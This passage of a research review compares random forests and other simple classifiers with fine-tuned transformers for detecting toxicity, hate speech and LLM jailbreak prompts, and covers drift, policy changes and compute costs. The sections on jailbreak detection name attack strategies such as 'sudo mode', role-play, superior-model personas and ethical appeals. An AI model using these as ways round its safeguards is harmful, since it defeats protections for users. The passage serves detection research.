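*Feature Engineering in the Transformer Era* (2025) compared a random forest with ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on 40,000 comments from a collection published by Jigsaw. About 14% of the comments were toxic. All the models trained on the same 24,000 comments, and the traditional ones used TF-IDF on the 20,000 most common single words and word pairs. On the 8,000 test comments, the forest and ALBERT both had a weighted F1 of about 0.85, but the forest's AUC was 0.755 and ALBERT's was 0.935.

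Given a random toxic comment and a random harmless one, the forest gave the harmless one the higher toxicity score about a quarter of the time, and ALBERT did so about one time in fifteen. The weighted F1 barely reflects this difference, because a program that labelled every comment harmless would score 0.79. Logistic regression and boosted trees had slightly higher AUCs than the forest, at 0.778 and 0.785, but were still far below ALBERT. The researchers tuned all the models, so poor tuning of the simple ones is unlikely to explain the gap.

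Nge and colleagues used Delta TF-IDF, which weights a word by how differently it occurs in hateful and harmless texts. Leaving aside the tweets on which several models ranked texts worse than chance, their results before any augmentation were:

| Dataset | Accuracy, Delta TF-IDF | Accuracy, RoBERTa | Macro-F1, Delta TF-IDF | Macro-F1, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab and Reddit | 0.889 | 0.910 | 0.874 | 0.902 |
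| Stormfront | 0.897 | 0.931 | 0.558 | 0.811 |
| All sources merged | 0.821 | 0.872 | 0.777 | 0.856 |

On Stormfront, the accuracies are only 3.4 points apart, but labelling everything harmless would have scored 0.891. The accuracy and macro-F1 together imply that the Delta TF-IDF model caught about one hateful sentence in ten, and RoBERTa about six in ten. The AUCs are closer, at 0.819 and 0.846, so a lower threshold for the simple model would probably have recovered some of the difference. (RoBERTa's AUC may be unusually low here. It rose to 0.932 when Nge and colleagues added class weights and synthetic examples.)

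The Delta TF-IDF model's scores with augmented data aren't comparable with RoBERTa's, although its macro-F1 is higher on all four datasets. The class balance changed in its Stormfront test data, and probably in the other three test sets too, because its accuracy and macro-F1 match to three decimals on each dataset.

The random forest also scores lower than an LSTM, a kind of neural network that predates the transformer, at detecting cyberbullying in Bangla. *A Fusion of context-aware based BanglaBERT and Two-Layer Stacked LSTM Framework* (2026) reports that the forest was the best of five traditional models, with an accuracy of 89.0% and an F1 of 0.758. The LSTM had an accuracy of 91.5% and an F1 of 0.825.

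### A near tie on jailbreaks

The comparison closest to a fair match comes from Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*. They gave a 300-tree forest TF-IDF features plus eight readable measures, such as length, the share of capital letters and repetition. Its opponent was DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned with LoRA on the same training data. They tested both on jailbreaks, hate speech, toxicity and personal information, along with an SVM on word and character n-grams:

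| Task | Test texts | Accuracy, forest | Accuracy, DeBERTa | F1, forest | F1, SVM | F1, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 5,924 | 95.8% | 96.1% | 0.960 | 0.964 | 0.963 |
| Hate speech | 235,475 | 84.7% | 89.2% | 0.850 | 0.838 | 0.889 |
| Toxicity | 647,725 | 94.0% | 89.8% | 0.528 | 0.603 | 0.598 |
| Personal information | 15,094 | 98.1% | 99.4% | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.997 |

On jailbreaks the difference in accuracy is 0.3 points, or about 18 prompts. The published scores don't show how often the two models disagree, but they do set a limit. With error rates of 4.2% and 3.9%, the models can differ in correctness on at most 8.1% of the prompts. In that worst case, the standard error of the gap is

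$$\sqrt{0.081/5{,}924} = 0.0037$$

and the 90% interval for the forest minus DeBERTa runs from −0.9 to +0.3 points. These two trained models are therefore equivalent on this test with a margin of 1 point. Repeating the training with other seeds could widen the interval.

Majhi and colleagues used a single, untuned LoRA setting, and a better-tuned DeBERTa might outperform the random forest. Gemma-2B, a larger transformer with the same LoRA setting, had an F1 of 0.974. The data may also have made the task easy. The prompts came from nine public collections, and the researchers checked only for exact copies shared between the training and test data. Jailbreak collections tend to reuse the same template with different requests, so near-copies could end up in both sets.

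On toxicity, the forest had a lower F1 than DeBERTa but higher accuracy. The two models traded off precision and recall very differently. The forest caught 42% of the toxic comments with a precision of 72%, while DeBERTa caught 93% with a precision of 44%. We would need the AUC, or recall at the same false-positive rate, to determine which model is better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones, because F1 and accuracy are not enough.

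Both models score high on personal information, with only a small gap between them, but the forest makes about three times as many errors as the transformer (1.9% against 0.6%).

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), by contrast, fine-tuned BERT clearly beat every other combination of features and classifier at recognising known jailbreaks, on all measures. Whether random forests and transformers tie on jailbreaks therefore seems to depend on the collection of prompts.

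### Wins over detectors trained on other data

Some of the best results for simple models come from comparisons with ready-made detectors. On JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts from Reddit, Discord and similar places, Galinkin and Sablotny's random forest on embeddings got an F1 of 0.960. PromptGuard, a small transformer from Meta, got 0.303 and wrongly flagged 51% of the harmless prompts. On Galinkin and Sablotny's own test set, the forest got 0.833 and PromptGuard got 0.452.

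But the forest had trained on similar data and PromptGuard hadn't. The test set was a random fifth of the forest's data collection. JailbreakHub comes from the same research paper as 16,545 of the prompts in that collection (counted before duplicates were removed), so the forest may have trained on some of the JailbreakHub test prompts. On ToxicChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations without this connection, PromptGuard scored 0.529 and the forest scored 0.283, missing 81% of the jailbreaks.

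Galinkin and Sablotny suggest that embeddings plus a separate classifier may work better than fine-tuning. Their experiment can't establish this because they didn't fine-tune a transformer on their own training data. They list fine-tuning the embedding model together with the classifier as future work.

*GuardNet* (2026) cites a result from Corll in which an SVM on character n-grams had an F1 of 0.921 and Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 had 0.591. Majhi and colleagues tested six ready-made detectors on their jailbreak data, and the best had an F1 of 0.757, about 20 points below the DeBERTa they had fine-tuned themselves. These results are useful for choosing between training a small model and downloading a large one, but they are little help to someone who has labelled data and could fine-tune a transformer on it.

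### Forests on named features alone

None of these comparisons includes a forest that uses only features a person chose and named. Majhi and colleagues combined eight readable measures with at least 5,000 n-gram features, so the readable measures may have contributed little to the tie on jailbreaks. Nguyen and colleagues built a forest on four named ratings but did not compare it with a fine-tuned transformer, and xList-Hate uses a single tree.

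*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It combined RoBERTa's predictions with readable signals about a prompt's structure. On data like the training data, RoBERTa's macro-F1 was about 0.95 with or without the signals, presumably because RoBERTa had already learned whatever they could add there. This result doesn't show how well the signals would do alone, so a forest with good named features could still come close to RoBERTa. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on harmful text.

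### When a forest is likely to match

Among the factors that can narrow the gap between random forests and transformers, useful metadata has the clearest direct evidence. When *Feature Engineering in the Transformer Era* added eight pieces of information about each comment, the random forest's AUC rose from 0.755 to 0.976 and that of ALBERT, a transformer, rose from 0.935 to 0.979. The gap between them shrank from 0.180 to 0.003. Boosted trees reached 0.980.

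Much of this information wouldn't exist when a platform first has to judge a comment. Five of the eight features count readers' reactions, such as "likes" and "disagree", which only accumulate after publication, as the study acknowledges. A sixth is the comment's rating, which the study describes as a moderator's score. A seventh is the number of people who annotated the comment for toxicity, which would partly reveal the label if the dataset's creators sent suspicious comments to more annotators. The result therefore supports using a forest to review old threads, but it is weak evidence for using one to screen new posts. Information that exists at the time of posting, such as the age of the account, might also help, but the study didn't test it.

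There is also direct evidence that mishandling a transformer can let a simpler model match or even beat it. In Abusaqer and colleagues' study, using cleaned text removed more than half of the gap. In the MetaHate study, the SVM had an F1 of 0.838, 19 points higher than GPT-2's 0.650, which came from an apparently failed run. A paper that included only those two models could have reported that TF-IDF was much better.

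Explicit vocabulary probably narrows the gap, though the evidence is less direct. If a few words are enough to identify the label, a tree can test for them. On the Davidson tweets, a single decision tree had an F1 of 0.968, only a point below RoBERTa, so a fairly small number of words must be enough to classify most of the tweets. The same may be true of jailbreak prompts with stock phrases. In the Jigsaw comments, the traditional models often missed sarcasm and veiled insults without swear words, and ALBERT caught many of them.

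But a simple model can miss hate even when it is explicit. Nge and colleagues describe the hate on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, as explicit, and their simple model missed about 90% of it, perhaps because the forum's harmless sentences use much of the same vocabulary as the hateful ones. A direct test of whether explicitness matters would compare both models on explicit and veiled texts from the same source, with the same number of training examples of each.

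The idea that simple models do better when there are few labels has mixed support, and the best evidence for it comes from detecting hope speech rather than harmful text. *Hope Speech Detection in Social Media English Corpora* (Ramos, Calvo and Kolesnikova, 2025) compared a linear SVM, RoBERTa and a multilingual version of RoBERTa using 4,541 training texts, and all three had a macro-F1 of 0.79. The test set had 2,065 texts, so a real difference of two points could easily have gone unnoticed. Other developers had also already fine-tuned the transformers for hate speech and for identifying languages, which may have helped or hurt their scores.

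The evidence on harmful text suggests the opposite. Abusaqer and colleagues found the largest gap on their smallest dataset, where the forest had an F1 of 0.61 and RoBERTa 0.80. The forest caught about half of the insults and RoBERTa 82%, at similar precision. Pretraining may explain this, since it gives RoBERTa some information about words that appear only once or twice in the training data, while the forest has only those examples to learn from. However, the gap doesn't shrink steadily as the datasets grow, and the datasets differ in much more than size. A builder can easily test how the amount of data affects the gap by training both models on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 of their own texts and plotting the scores.

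The case for using a forest on long texts is an inference from Lin and colleagues' tests on legal documents, which used linear models rather than forests. A transformer with a longer input limit removes most of the advantage.

Noisy labels can make two models look closer than they are. Chapagain and colleagues suspect that some MetaHate comments have the wrong label. If 10% did, at random, the measured gap of 3.9 points between the SVM and RoBERTa would mean a true gap of 3.9/0.8, or 4.9 points. Noise in the training labels could also harm one model more than the other. None of these studies tested that, for example by changing some of the training labels and scoring both models on correct ones.

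## What happens when the text, the targets or the policy change

A classifier learns from texts that people wrote in one period and annotators labelled under one policy. Later, users coin new words, pick new targets or express contempt without a slur, and the platform changes its policy. Fine-tuned transformers lose a lot of accuracy after such changes. Hardly anyone has measured the loss for random forests over word features, but linear models over words, the nearest substitute, usually lose about as much accuracy as transformers. So the transformer usually remains more accurate, though often not accurate enough to be much use.

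### New words, topics and targets

Suppose users coin a slur for Norlanders, "norps", after the builder has collected the training data. A forest on TF-IDF features has no feature for the new word in a post such as "Send the norps home". The other words are common, so the post takes the "no" branch at nearly every test, ends up in leaves full of ordinary posts and gets a low score.

A transformer at least receives the pieces of "norps", and it can also use the rest of the sentence. If the training data contained similar posts about other groups, "Send the … home" may be enough for a high score. Otherwise, the transformer can give the post a very low score too.

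Old words with new meanings are probably harder for both random forests and fine-tuned transformers to handle. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) points out that words people once found acceptable can become abusive. Both models may have learned from the training data that such a word is harmless.

Performance can decline quickly. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), which studies language change in comment moderation, cites an Italian test in which F1 fell within six months by 0.227 for BERT and 0.284 for an SVM. *HALTT* (2026), which builds a lexicon of hateful words covering more than a century, describes sharp drops on text from other periods as a consistent finding.

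A change of target can lower performance just as much. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, built separate collections of hate speech against ten groups, including women, Muslims and Arabs, and Jews. Each collection drew equally on the same four datasets, so differences between sources can't explain the results. DistilBERT often had an F1 above 0.70 when trained and tested on the same target, and below 0.40 when the targets differed. Logistic regression on single words scored at least 0.10 lower, with a similar pattern across groups. The words most typical of hate against a group often came from stereotypes about it or from its history, which helps explain why they were little use for detecting hate against another group.

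Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, compared an SVM with several transformers across twelve test sets of tweets. The best single training set for both the SVM and BERTweet, a transformer pretrained on tweets, was part of Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of social media comments. The macro-F1 scores below come from training both on those 5,291 tweets, and the averages are recalculated from the scores on the individual datasets:

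| Test data | SVM | BERTweet |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.800 | 0.893 |
| Average of the 11 other datasets | 0.468 | 0.555 |
| Of these, prejudice against East Asians during COVID-19 | 0.048 | 0.133 |

Both models lost about 33 points, so the SVM stayed about 9 points behind. On the COVID-19 tweets, of which 746 were hateful and 21 harmless, the SVM scored barely above the 0.027 that a program would get by labelling everything harmless.

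More varied training data helped both. With a mixed sample of the same size from all the datasets, the average over the twelve test sets rose from 0.496 to 0.622 for the SVM and from 0.584 to 0.686 for BERTweet. (Every test set then had related training data, so this isn't evidence that the models would cope with the next new target.)

None of these tests includes a random forest. The cross-dataset studies compared in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) used SVMs, fastText, a small neural network, BERT or a mix of types. Galinkin and Sablotny's forest did badly on prompts from a new source, but it used embeddings rather than word features. Outside hate speech, Verma's fake-news audit found an exception to the usual pattern, in which a linear model did much better on new subjects than DistilBERT. To find out how a particular forest would do, a builder has to test it on held-out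 texts, either the newest ones or those about one target group at a time.

### How the decline shows in monitoring

With a word-based forest, the share of incoming words that aren't in the vocabulary gives an early warning of change. The builder can also list the unknown words whose use is growing fastest, and "norps" would soon appear there. The same list is useful for a transformer, which has no unknown words of its own to count.

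The share of texts that get each label is another useful measure. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) reports an extreme case in Urdu fake news detection, where a fine-tuned transformer labelled 99.7% of 13,388 articles from a new source as fake, although half were genuine. Anyone looking at the daily totals would have noticed. A classifier that flags too little is harder to notice, because a drop from 1% of posts flagged to 0.6% could also mean that users were posting less hate.

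To tell these apart, people have to label some of the posts that the classifier didn't flag. On a platform with 100,000 posts, 1,000 of them harmful, a fall in recall from 75% to 50% doubles the missed harmful posts from 250 to 500. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged posts would then contain about 50 missed ones instead of 25, a difference too large to be chance. Labelling only posts that users have reported is cheaper and finds more of them, but it leaves out hate that nobody reports. Checking only posts that score just below the threshold works poorly, because posts with new words can score close to zero.

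### Jailbreaks of an unseen type

The authors of jailbreak prompts also keep inventing new strategies. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, from October 2025, is the nearest thing to a test of a forest in this area, because it includes Extra Trees, a close relative of the random forest that picks its cut-off points at random. On known types of jailbreak, averaged over 30 random splits of the data, the results were:

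| Features | Classifier | AUC | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Logistic regression | 0.954 | 15.1% |
| TF-IDF | Boosted trees | 0.987 | 6.6% |
| TF-IDF | Extra Trees | 0.986 | 4.2% |
| BERT embeddings, not fine-tuned | Extra Trees | 0.904 | 26.7% |
| Raw text | Fine-tuned BERT | 0.997 | 1.7% |

Extra Trees on plain word features came close to fine-tuned BERT, and did far better than the same algorithm on embeddings.

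For each of five prompt types, the researchers then held out all prompts of that type, trained BERT on the rest, and tested it on the held-out prompts. BERT missed none of the prompts that tell the chatbot to act as a superior model or to enter "sudo mode". It missed 4% of those that use role-play or simulate a jailbreak, and 8% of those that make an ethical appeal for breaking the rules. The AUC was at least 0.99 for all five types.

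The model may generalise less well than this result suggests, because the held-out types may not have been very new to it. Three of the five belong to the same family, so when one of them was held out, its close relatives stayed in the training data. People had labelled the type of only some of the prompts, and BERT classifiers with an accuracy of just over 80% labelled the rest, so some prompts of the "unseen" type were probably mislabelled and stayed in the training data. Ethical appeals, the type least like the others, had the most misses. The researchers tested only BERT on unseen types, so it is unclear whether Extra Trees would have lost more.

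### Harm without slurs

"Norlanders belong in a zoo" is hateful, although none of its words is hateful on its own. A random forest that uses single words as features can catch it only if "zoo" appeared in hateful training posts, and then it may also flag a post about a Norlander family's trip to the zoo. It may also flag harmless text that contains hateful words, such as "No Norlander deserves to die." A transformer can in principle handle both problems.

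Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, tested how well transformers do this in practice. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, and wrote 29 tests with 3,728 short texts in all. Eighteen tests cover forms of hate, and eleven cover harmless texts that resemble it. They ran two BERT models and two commercial ones, including Google Jigsaw's Perspective. The table shows the percentage of texts that each model classified correctly:

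| Test | Correct label | BERT, first model | BERT, second model | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit dehumanisation ("… are scum") | hateful | 91.4 | 80.7 | 98.6 |
| Implicit derogation ("… belong in a zoo") | hateful | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 |
| Hate with a slur | hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group itself | harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 |
| Negated hate ("No … deserves to die") | harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
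| Quoting hate to denounce it | harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
| Neutral mention of a group | harmless | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 |

All three models were worse at detecting implicit derogation than explicit dehumanisation. They were even worse at detecting hate with slurs, so the absence of slurs doesn't fully explain why implicit derogation is hard to detect.

The first BERT model scored 71.4% on implicit derogation, but it may have caught much of it simply because the texts named a group. The model also wrongly flagged 79.4% of neutral mentions of a group, such as "I live with two Norlanders". Deliberately disguised wording lowered the accuracy of both BERT models.

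The other commercial model, SiftNinja, scored 96.2% on negated hate, which is harmless, but it detected none of the implicit derogation and very little of most other kinds of hate. A classifier that rarely flags anything does well on harmless text, so a builder needs the results on both harmless and hateful text to judge it.

There are no HateCheck results for a random forest, but Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, tested both DistilBERT and logistic regression on word and character n-grams. DistilBERT had a macro-F1 of 0.273 on HateCheck after training on Measuring Hate Speech and 0.334 after training on HateXplain. Labelling every text harmless would score 0.238, and labelling every text hateful 0.407. The n-gram models trained on the same data scored below 0.49.

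DistilBERT scored much higher, at 0.845, after training on a dataset whose annotators had written texts to fool classifiers, so its failures had a lot to do with the training data. Large language models now make few of these mistakes even without training on the task, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 0.976.

Day-to-day monitoring is unlikely to reveal that a classifier misses implicit hate. If it has never flagged such posts, continuing to miss them doesn't change the total number of flagged posts. Users' reports about posts that stayed up may reveal these misses, while appeals from people who quoted abuse to object to it reveal posts that were wrongly flagged. A fixed set of test cases, written for the platform's own policy and run on every new version of the classifier, would find both kinds of error earlier.

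### Ten questions and a decision tree

xList-Hate, from February 2026, tries to avoid the dependence on wording by having a language model answer questions about meaning. Girón and colleagues took the ten questions from definitions of hate speech used by international organisations and social media companies. In shortened form, they are:

1. Does the text target anyone because of a protected characteristic?
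2. Is it insulting or derogatory towards them because of it?
3. Does it use slurs or negative stereotypes?
4. Does it dehumanise a group or portray it as a threat?
5. Does it blame a group for society's problems?
6. Does it call for excluding a group or denying it equal rights?
7. Does it threaten a group or wish it harm?
8. Does it call on others to commit violence?
9. Is the writer serious about the hateful message, and not quoting, reporting or joking?
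10. Would a member of the group reasonably feel attacked?

Each prompt contains a question, an explanation and a few examples, but the question is never whether the text is hate speech. The language model writes a short justification and then "yes" or "no". If it refuses, or the software can't read the answer, the software chooses whichever of the two words has the higher probability.

Girón and colleagues used scikit-learn's default settings for the decision tree that scores the answers, except that they required every leaf to hold at least 1% of the training data, which allows at most 100 leaves. Ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible combinations, and any two texts with the same combination get the same score. The abusive post about Norlanders and the complaint quoting it, which the toy tree didn't separate, should at least differ on question 9.

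The researchers trained on three datasets, one at a time: Measuring Hate Speech, HateXplain and Stormfront. They tested on all three and on two more, HateCheck and ETHOS, a small set of social media comments. "Elsewhere" in the table is the average AUC on the four datasets that the model didn't train on:

| Training data | Tested on | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Checklist with Mistral 24B | Mistral 24B, fine-tuned |
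|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | same dataset | 0.872 | 0.842 | 0.912 |
| | elsewhere | 0.738 | 0.897 | 0.910 |
| HateXplain | same dataset | 0.873 | 0.830 | 0.924 |
| | elsewhere | 0.709 | 0.901 | 0.658 |
| Stormfront | same dataset | 0.890 | 0.934 | 0.934 |
| | elsewhere | 0.751 | 0.863 | 0.809 |

The checklist generalises far better than RoBERTa, but this can't be explained by its interpretable tree alone. The checklist also uses a Mistral language model with 24 billion parameters, nearly 200 times as many as RoBERTa. When Girón and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on Measuring Hate Speech, with no checklist and no tree, it did better than the checklist both on that dataset and on others.

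Llama with 1 billion parameters, the smallest language model in the study, was trained on Measuring Hate Speech and had an average AUC on other datasets of 0.851 when fine-tuned and 0.684 with the checklist. The fine-tuned model, which is somewhat larger than RoBERTa, beat it by 11 points without using any checklist questions. The checklist did worse than RoBERTa when it lacked a capable model to answer its questions.

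The checklist did better when the training data were narrower. In tests on the other datasets across eight language models, it beat fine-tuning in no comparisons after training on Measuring Hate Speech, five after HateXplain and three after Stormfront. Mistral 24B's 24-point win after HateXplain looks more like the result of a bad fine-tuning run than a typical result, because the fine-tuned model got an AUC of only 0.524 on HateCheck, close to chance, while the fine-tuned 7-billion version of Mistral got 0.915. The other four wins after HateXplain were by 1 to 3 points. A checklist may offer some protection when the training data don't represent later texts, but the study doesn't report the spread over random seeds, and differences this small could be noise.

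The DeBERTa run with an AUC of 0.149 is from the same HateXplain experiments. Reversing its scores would give 0.851 on HateXplain and an average of 0.712 elsewhere, almost the same as RoBERTa's 0.709. The model had apparently learned about as much as RoBERTa, and someone had probably swapped the labels or read the wrong output. After training on Stormfront, DeBERTa scored 0.615 on that dataset and averaged exactly 0.500 elsewhere, an average that reversing the scores wouldn't change.

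The failure also exposes a problem with relative AUC, which Girón and colleagues use to measure robustness:

$$\text{relative AUC} = \frac{\text{AUC on another dataset}}{\text{AUC on the training dataset's own test data}}$$

DeBERTa's average relative AUC after training on HateXplain was 194%, the highest in the study, because it did even worse on HateXplain than on the other datasets. The measure is inflated for any model with a low starting score, including the checklist after training on Measuring Hate Speech. Comparing the AUCs themselves is a better way to choose a classifier for new text.

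The checklist also beat asking the same language models a single question about whether the text was hate speech. For Mistral 24B, the gain was 0.08 to 0.18 AUC, depending on the dataset. But the checklist had worked examples in its prompts and a tree trained on another dataset's labels, and the single question had neither. Paschalides and colleagues compared a single question with a split one, giving both the same definition and combining the split answers with a fixed rule. Splitting the question significantly helped in 6 of 30 cases and hurt in 11. For three of the models, they also tuned the single question's threshold on 200 labelled texts. Splitting was significantly better than the tuned single question in one of nine cases and significantly worse in three.

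### A new definition of what is banned

The correct label for a post can change with the definition of hate speech, even if the text stays the same. One of the datasets that Paschalides and colleagues used has a definition that excludes attacks on people for being men, white or heterosexual. The definition in Measuring Hate Speech covers hostility based on any innate characteristic. The same insult to men can therefore be labelled harmless in one dataset and hateful in the other, and a classifier given only the text cannot match both labels.

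Suppose 1,000 posts on a platform broke the old rules and the new rules ban another 500. A classifier that enforced the old rules perfectly now catches 1,000 of the 1,500 banned posts, a recall of 67%. A forest still sends the other 500 to leaves whose training texts were labelled harmless under the old rules, and a transformer still gives them the low scores it learned from those labels.

Monitoring the text won't show the effect of a policy change, because the vocabulary and the scores stay the same. Accuracy on the old test set won't change either, since its labels follow the old rules. The platform needs a new sample that annotators have labelled under the new policy by the day it takes effect. After that, successful appeals will reveal some posts that the classifier still wrongly flags.

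Retraining also requires new labels, but often not for every text. If the new policy only narrows the ban, the harmless training texts stay harmless, so annotators need to recheck only the harmful ones. If 10% of 20,000 training texts are harmful, that is 2,000 texts. If the policy only widens the ban, annotators have to look through the 18,000 harmless texts instead, though searching for likely candidates can shorten the work.

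Once the labels exist, the builder can refit a forest on the stored features or fine-tune the transformer again. The forest is quicker to refit, but it can only learn distinctions that its features capture. If the new policy exempts people who quote abuse to object to it, a forest over single words will have trouble learning the exemption however many new labels it gets. A transformer is more likely to learn it, given enough examples.

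With xList-Hate, the builder can keep the language model's stored answers and retrain only the tree, as Girón and colleagues point out. This works if the new policy combines the existing answers differently, for example by banning threats but no longer banning insults. It doesn't work if the policy draws a line that none of the questions covers. The first question explicitly excludes occupation as a protected characteristic, so a platform that wanted to protect nurses or journalists would have to rewrite it and run it again on all the training texts. (The running cost is the main drawback of the whole approach.)

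Giving a language model the new definition in its prompt avoids retraining, but the results are unpredictable. Paschalides and colleagues tested seven models on four datasets, with and without each dataset's definition. Adding the definition significantly improved agreement with the labels in 8 of the 28 comparisons, reduced it in 8 and made no clear difference in 12. It changed up to 28% of a model's decisions. In one comparison, it corrected 7% of the decisions and made another 14% wrong. Even CoPE, which its developers trained to apply written policies, agreed less with the labels on three of the four datasets when given the definition.

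Some of this may come from the labels, since annotators don't always follow the written definition. Either way, a platform can't assume that a model will enforce a policy correctly just because the policy is in the prompt. It has to check the model's decisions on labelled examples.

Those examples can also make a small model competitive again. GPT-6 Sol, given a written definition, had a macro-F1 of 0.604 when sorting 1,000 HateXplain posts into hateful, offensive and normal. Logistic regression on n-grams, trained on 5,000 posts with HateXplain's own labels, had 0.639, and DistilBERT had 0.629.

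## Counting compute, storage and training time

A random forest on word features needs far less computing per text than RoBERTa and runs well without a graphics card (GPU). But a random forest isn't always smaller than RoBERTa, and it can need far more computing if a large language model has to produce its features. The estimated savings therefore depend on whether the comparison includes storage and the computing used to produce features.

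### What to count

| Cost | Unit | What people easily leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature extraction | seconds per text | any other model that produces the features |
| Tuning | trials and hours | failed runs, and the repeats in cross-validation |
| Final training | hours on named hardware | extra random seeds |
| Storage | megabytes | the vocabulary, or an embedding model |
| Memory | peak gigabytes | training, which needs more than prediction |
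| Latency | milliseconds for one text | slow cases, and time on the network |
| Throughput | texts per second | the batch size |
| Energy | watt-hours per million texts | the processor, if only the GPU has a meter |
| Retraining | hours and dollars per year | new labels |
| Pretraining | a share of the original run | pretraining behind a forest's features |

The tester should time both models on the same CPU, and also time each on the hardware that suits it best. Timing them only on a CPU makes RoBERTa look slower than it would be in a system with a GPU. But if the tester only times RoBERTa on a GPU and the forest on a CPU, they can't tell how much of the difference comes from the hardware.

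The clock should start with the raw text, since preparing the features can take most of the time. In an example from scikit-learn's *Computational Performance*, preparing news articles from the Reuters agency took 100 to 500 times as long as the prediction itself. If prediction takes 0.01 milliseconds, preparation then takes 1 to 5 milliseconds, and a published time for the prediction alone is almost meaningless. (The preparation in that example included reading and parsing files, which a live system may not have to do.)

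The time for one training run should also be reported separately from the time for the whole search for good settings, as with the factors of 128 and 660 in Lin and colleagues' training times. Forests need searches too. Suppose a builder tries 40 forest settings with five-fold cross-validation, at 30 seconds per fit. Those 200 fits take 100 minutes. Fine-tuning RoBERTa with four learning rates and three seeds for each, at 8 minutes per run, takes 96 minutes. One forest trains 16 times faster than one RoBERTa, but the two searches take about the same time. The forest search still costs less because it doesn't need a GPU.

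Latency is the time taken to process one text, and throughput is the number of texts processed per second. Software processes texts more efficiently in batches than one at a time, so throughput can exceed the inverse of latency. For some scikit-learn models, batching makes processing 10 to 100 times faster per text. Latency matters for a chatbot filter that delays the answer, while throughput matters more for a nightly scan of old posts. The tester should report the 95th percentile of latency as well as the median, since a few very slow texts can be a problem even when the typical text is fast.

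### RoBERTa-base

At 4 bytes each, RoBERTa-base's 125 million parameters take up 500 MB, or 125 MB with 8-bit weights.

About 39 million of the parameters are in the table of token embeddings. The software only looks up one row of this table per token, which takes almost no arithmetic. The other 85 million or so are in the twelve layers, and every token passes through all of them. Each of these parameters takes two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter, for a total of about six.

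Take a training set of 48,000 posts, about the size of the pool that Abusaqer and colleagues used, with 64 tokens per post and three epochs. Fine-tuning then needs

$$6 \times 85{,}000{,}000 \times (48{,}000 \times 64 \times 3) = 4.7 \times 10^{15}$$

operations. A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would take 47 seconds, and one that sustains 10¹³ would take about 8 minutes. A processor that sustains 2 × 10¹¹ would take six and a half hours. Real runs take somewhat longer, because the software also has to load data, test the model and save it.

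The formula leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which add only about 1% to the computing for 64 tokens and 11% for 512. Padding every post to 512 tokens adds far more. The run then needs nearly nine times as much computing, most of it spent on filler. Padding only to the longest post in each batch avoids most of this.

Training also takes more memory than the 500 MB needed to store the model's parameters. For each parameter, the usual optimiser, Adam, keeps the value, its gradient and two running averages. At 4 bytes each, these take 2 GB in total, and the intermediate results for each batch need additional memory.

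Classifying one post of 64 tokens takes 2 × 85 million × 64, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ operations. The whole fine-tuning run therefore needs as much computing as classifying 432,000 posts. A platform with a million posts a day would classify that many in under half a day. For a busy system, the computing needed per prediction therefore matters much more than the training time that papers often emphasise.

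### The forest

A forest's size depends on how many nodes its trees have:

$$\text{size} = \text{trees} \times \text{nodes per tree} \times \text{bytes per node}$$

In scikit-learn 1.7.2, *_tree.pxd* defines a tree node as seven 8-byte fields and one 1-byte field. The fields include the feature, the cut-off point and the positions of the two nodes below. They total 57 bytes, which the compiler pads to 64. The library separately stores an 8-byte value for each class, so a node in a two-class forest takes 80 bytes.

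Nodes have since become larger. According to scikit-learn's *_tree.pyx*, a change to the development code in July 2026 added 32 bytes per node to support tests on categories. Every forest pays for this, even one that has no such tests. For 300 trees, the sizes are:

| Tree size | Nodes per tree | Forest at 80 bytes per node | Forest at 112 bytes per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 128 leaves | 255 | 6 MB | 9 MB |
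| about 5,000 leaves | 10,000 | 240 MB | 336 MB |
| one leaf per distinct post | 60,700 | 1,460 MB | 2,040 MB |

A tree with $L$ leaves has $2L-1$ nodes, so a tree with 128 leaves has 255. The middle row is a plausible size for trees fully grown on 48,000 posts. The last row is the worst case, in which each of the roughly 30,300 distinct posts in a tree's bootstrap sample has its own leaf.

A forest is small only if the builder limits how large its trees grow. The forest with fully grown trees takes 240 MB, about half the size of RoBERTa-base and nearly twice the size of its 8-bit version. It also gets larger with more training data, especially if the labels are noisy, while RoBERTa stays the same size. The forest in AlignTree has 50 trees of at most 64 leaves and needs at most 0.5 MB.

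Much of the data scikit-learn stores in each node, such as the impurity and the number of training texts, isn't needed for prediction. A more compact format could use 4 bytes each for the feature, the cut-off point or score, and the positions of the two child nodes, which would shrink the 240 MB forest to 48 MB. A comparison that uses a compressed RoBERTa should also use a compressed forest.

In *A Lightweight Approach to Detection of AI-Generated Texts Using Stylometric Features*, Aityan, Claster and colleagues (2025) measured a random forest of 100 trees at about 10.6 MB. The forest detects AI-written essays rather than harmful text. They trained it on about 16,000 essays with 68 features, such as sentence length and reading difficulty. At 80 bytes per node, 10.6 MB would mean about 1,300 nodes per tree.

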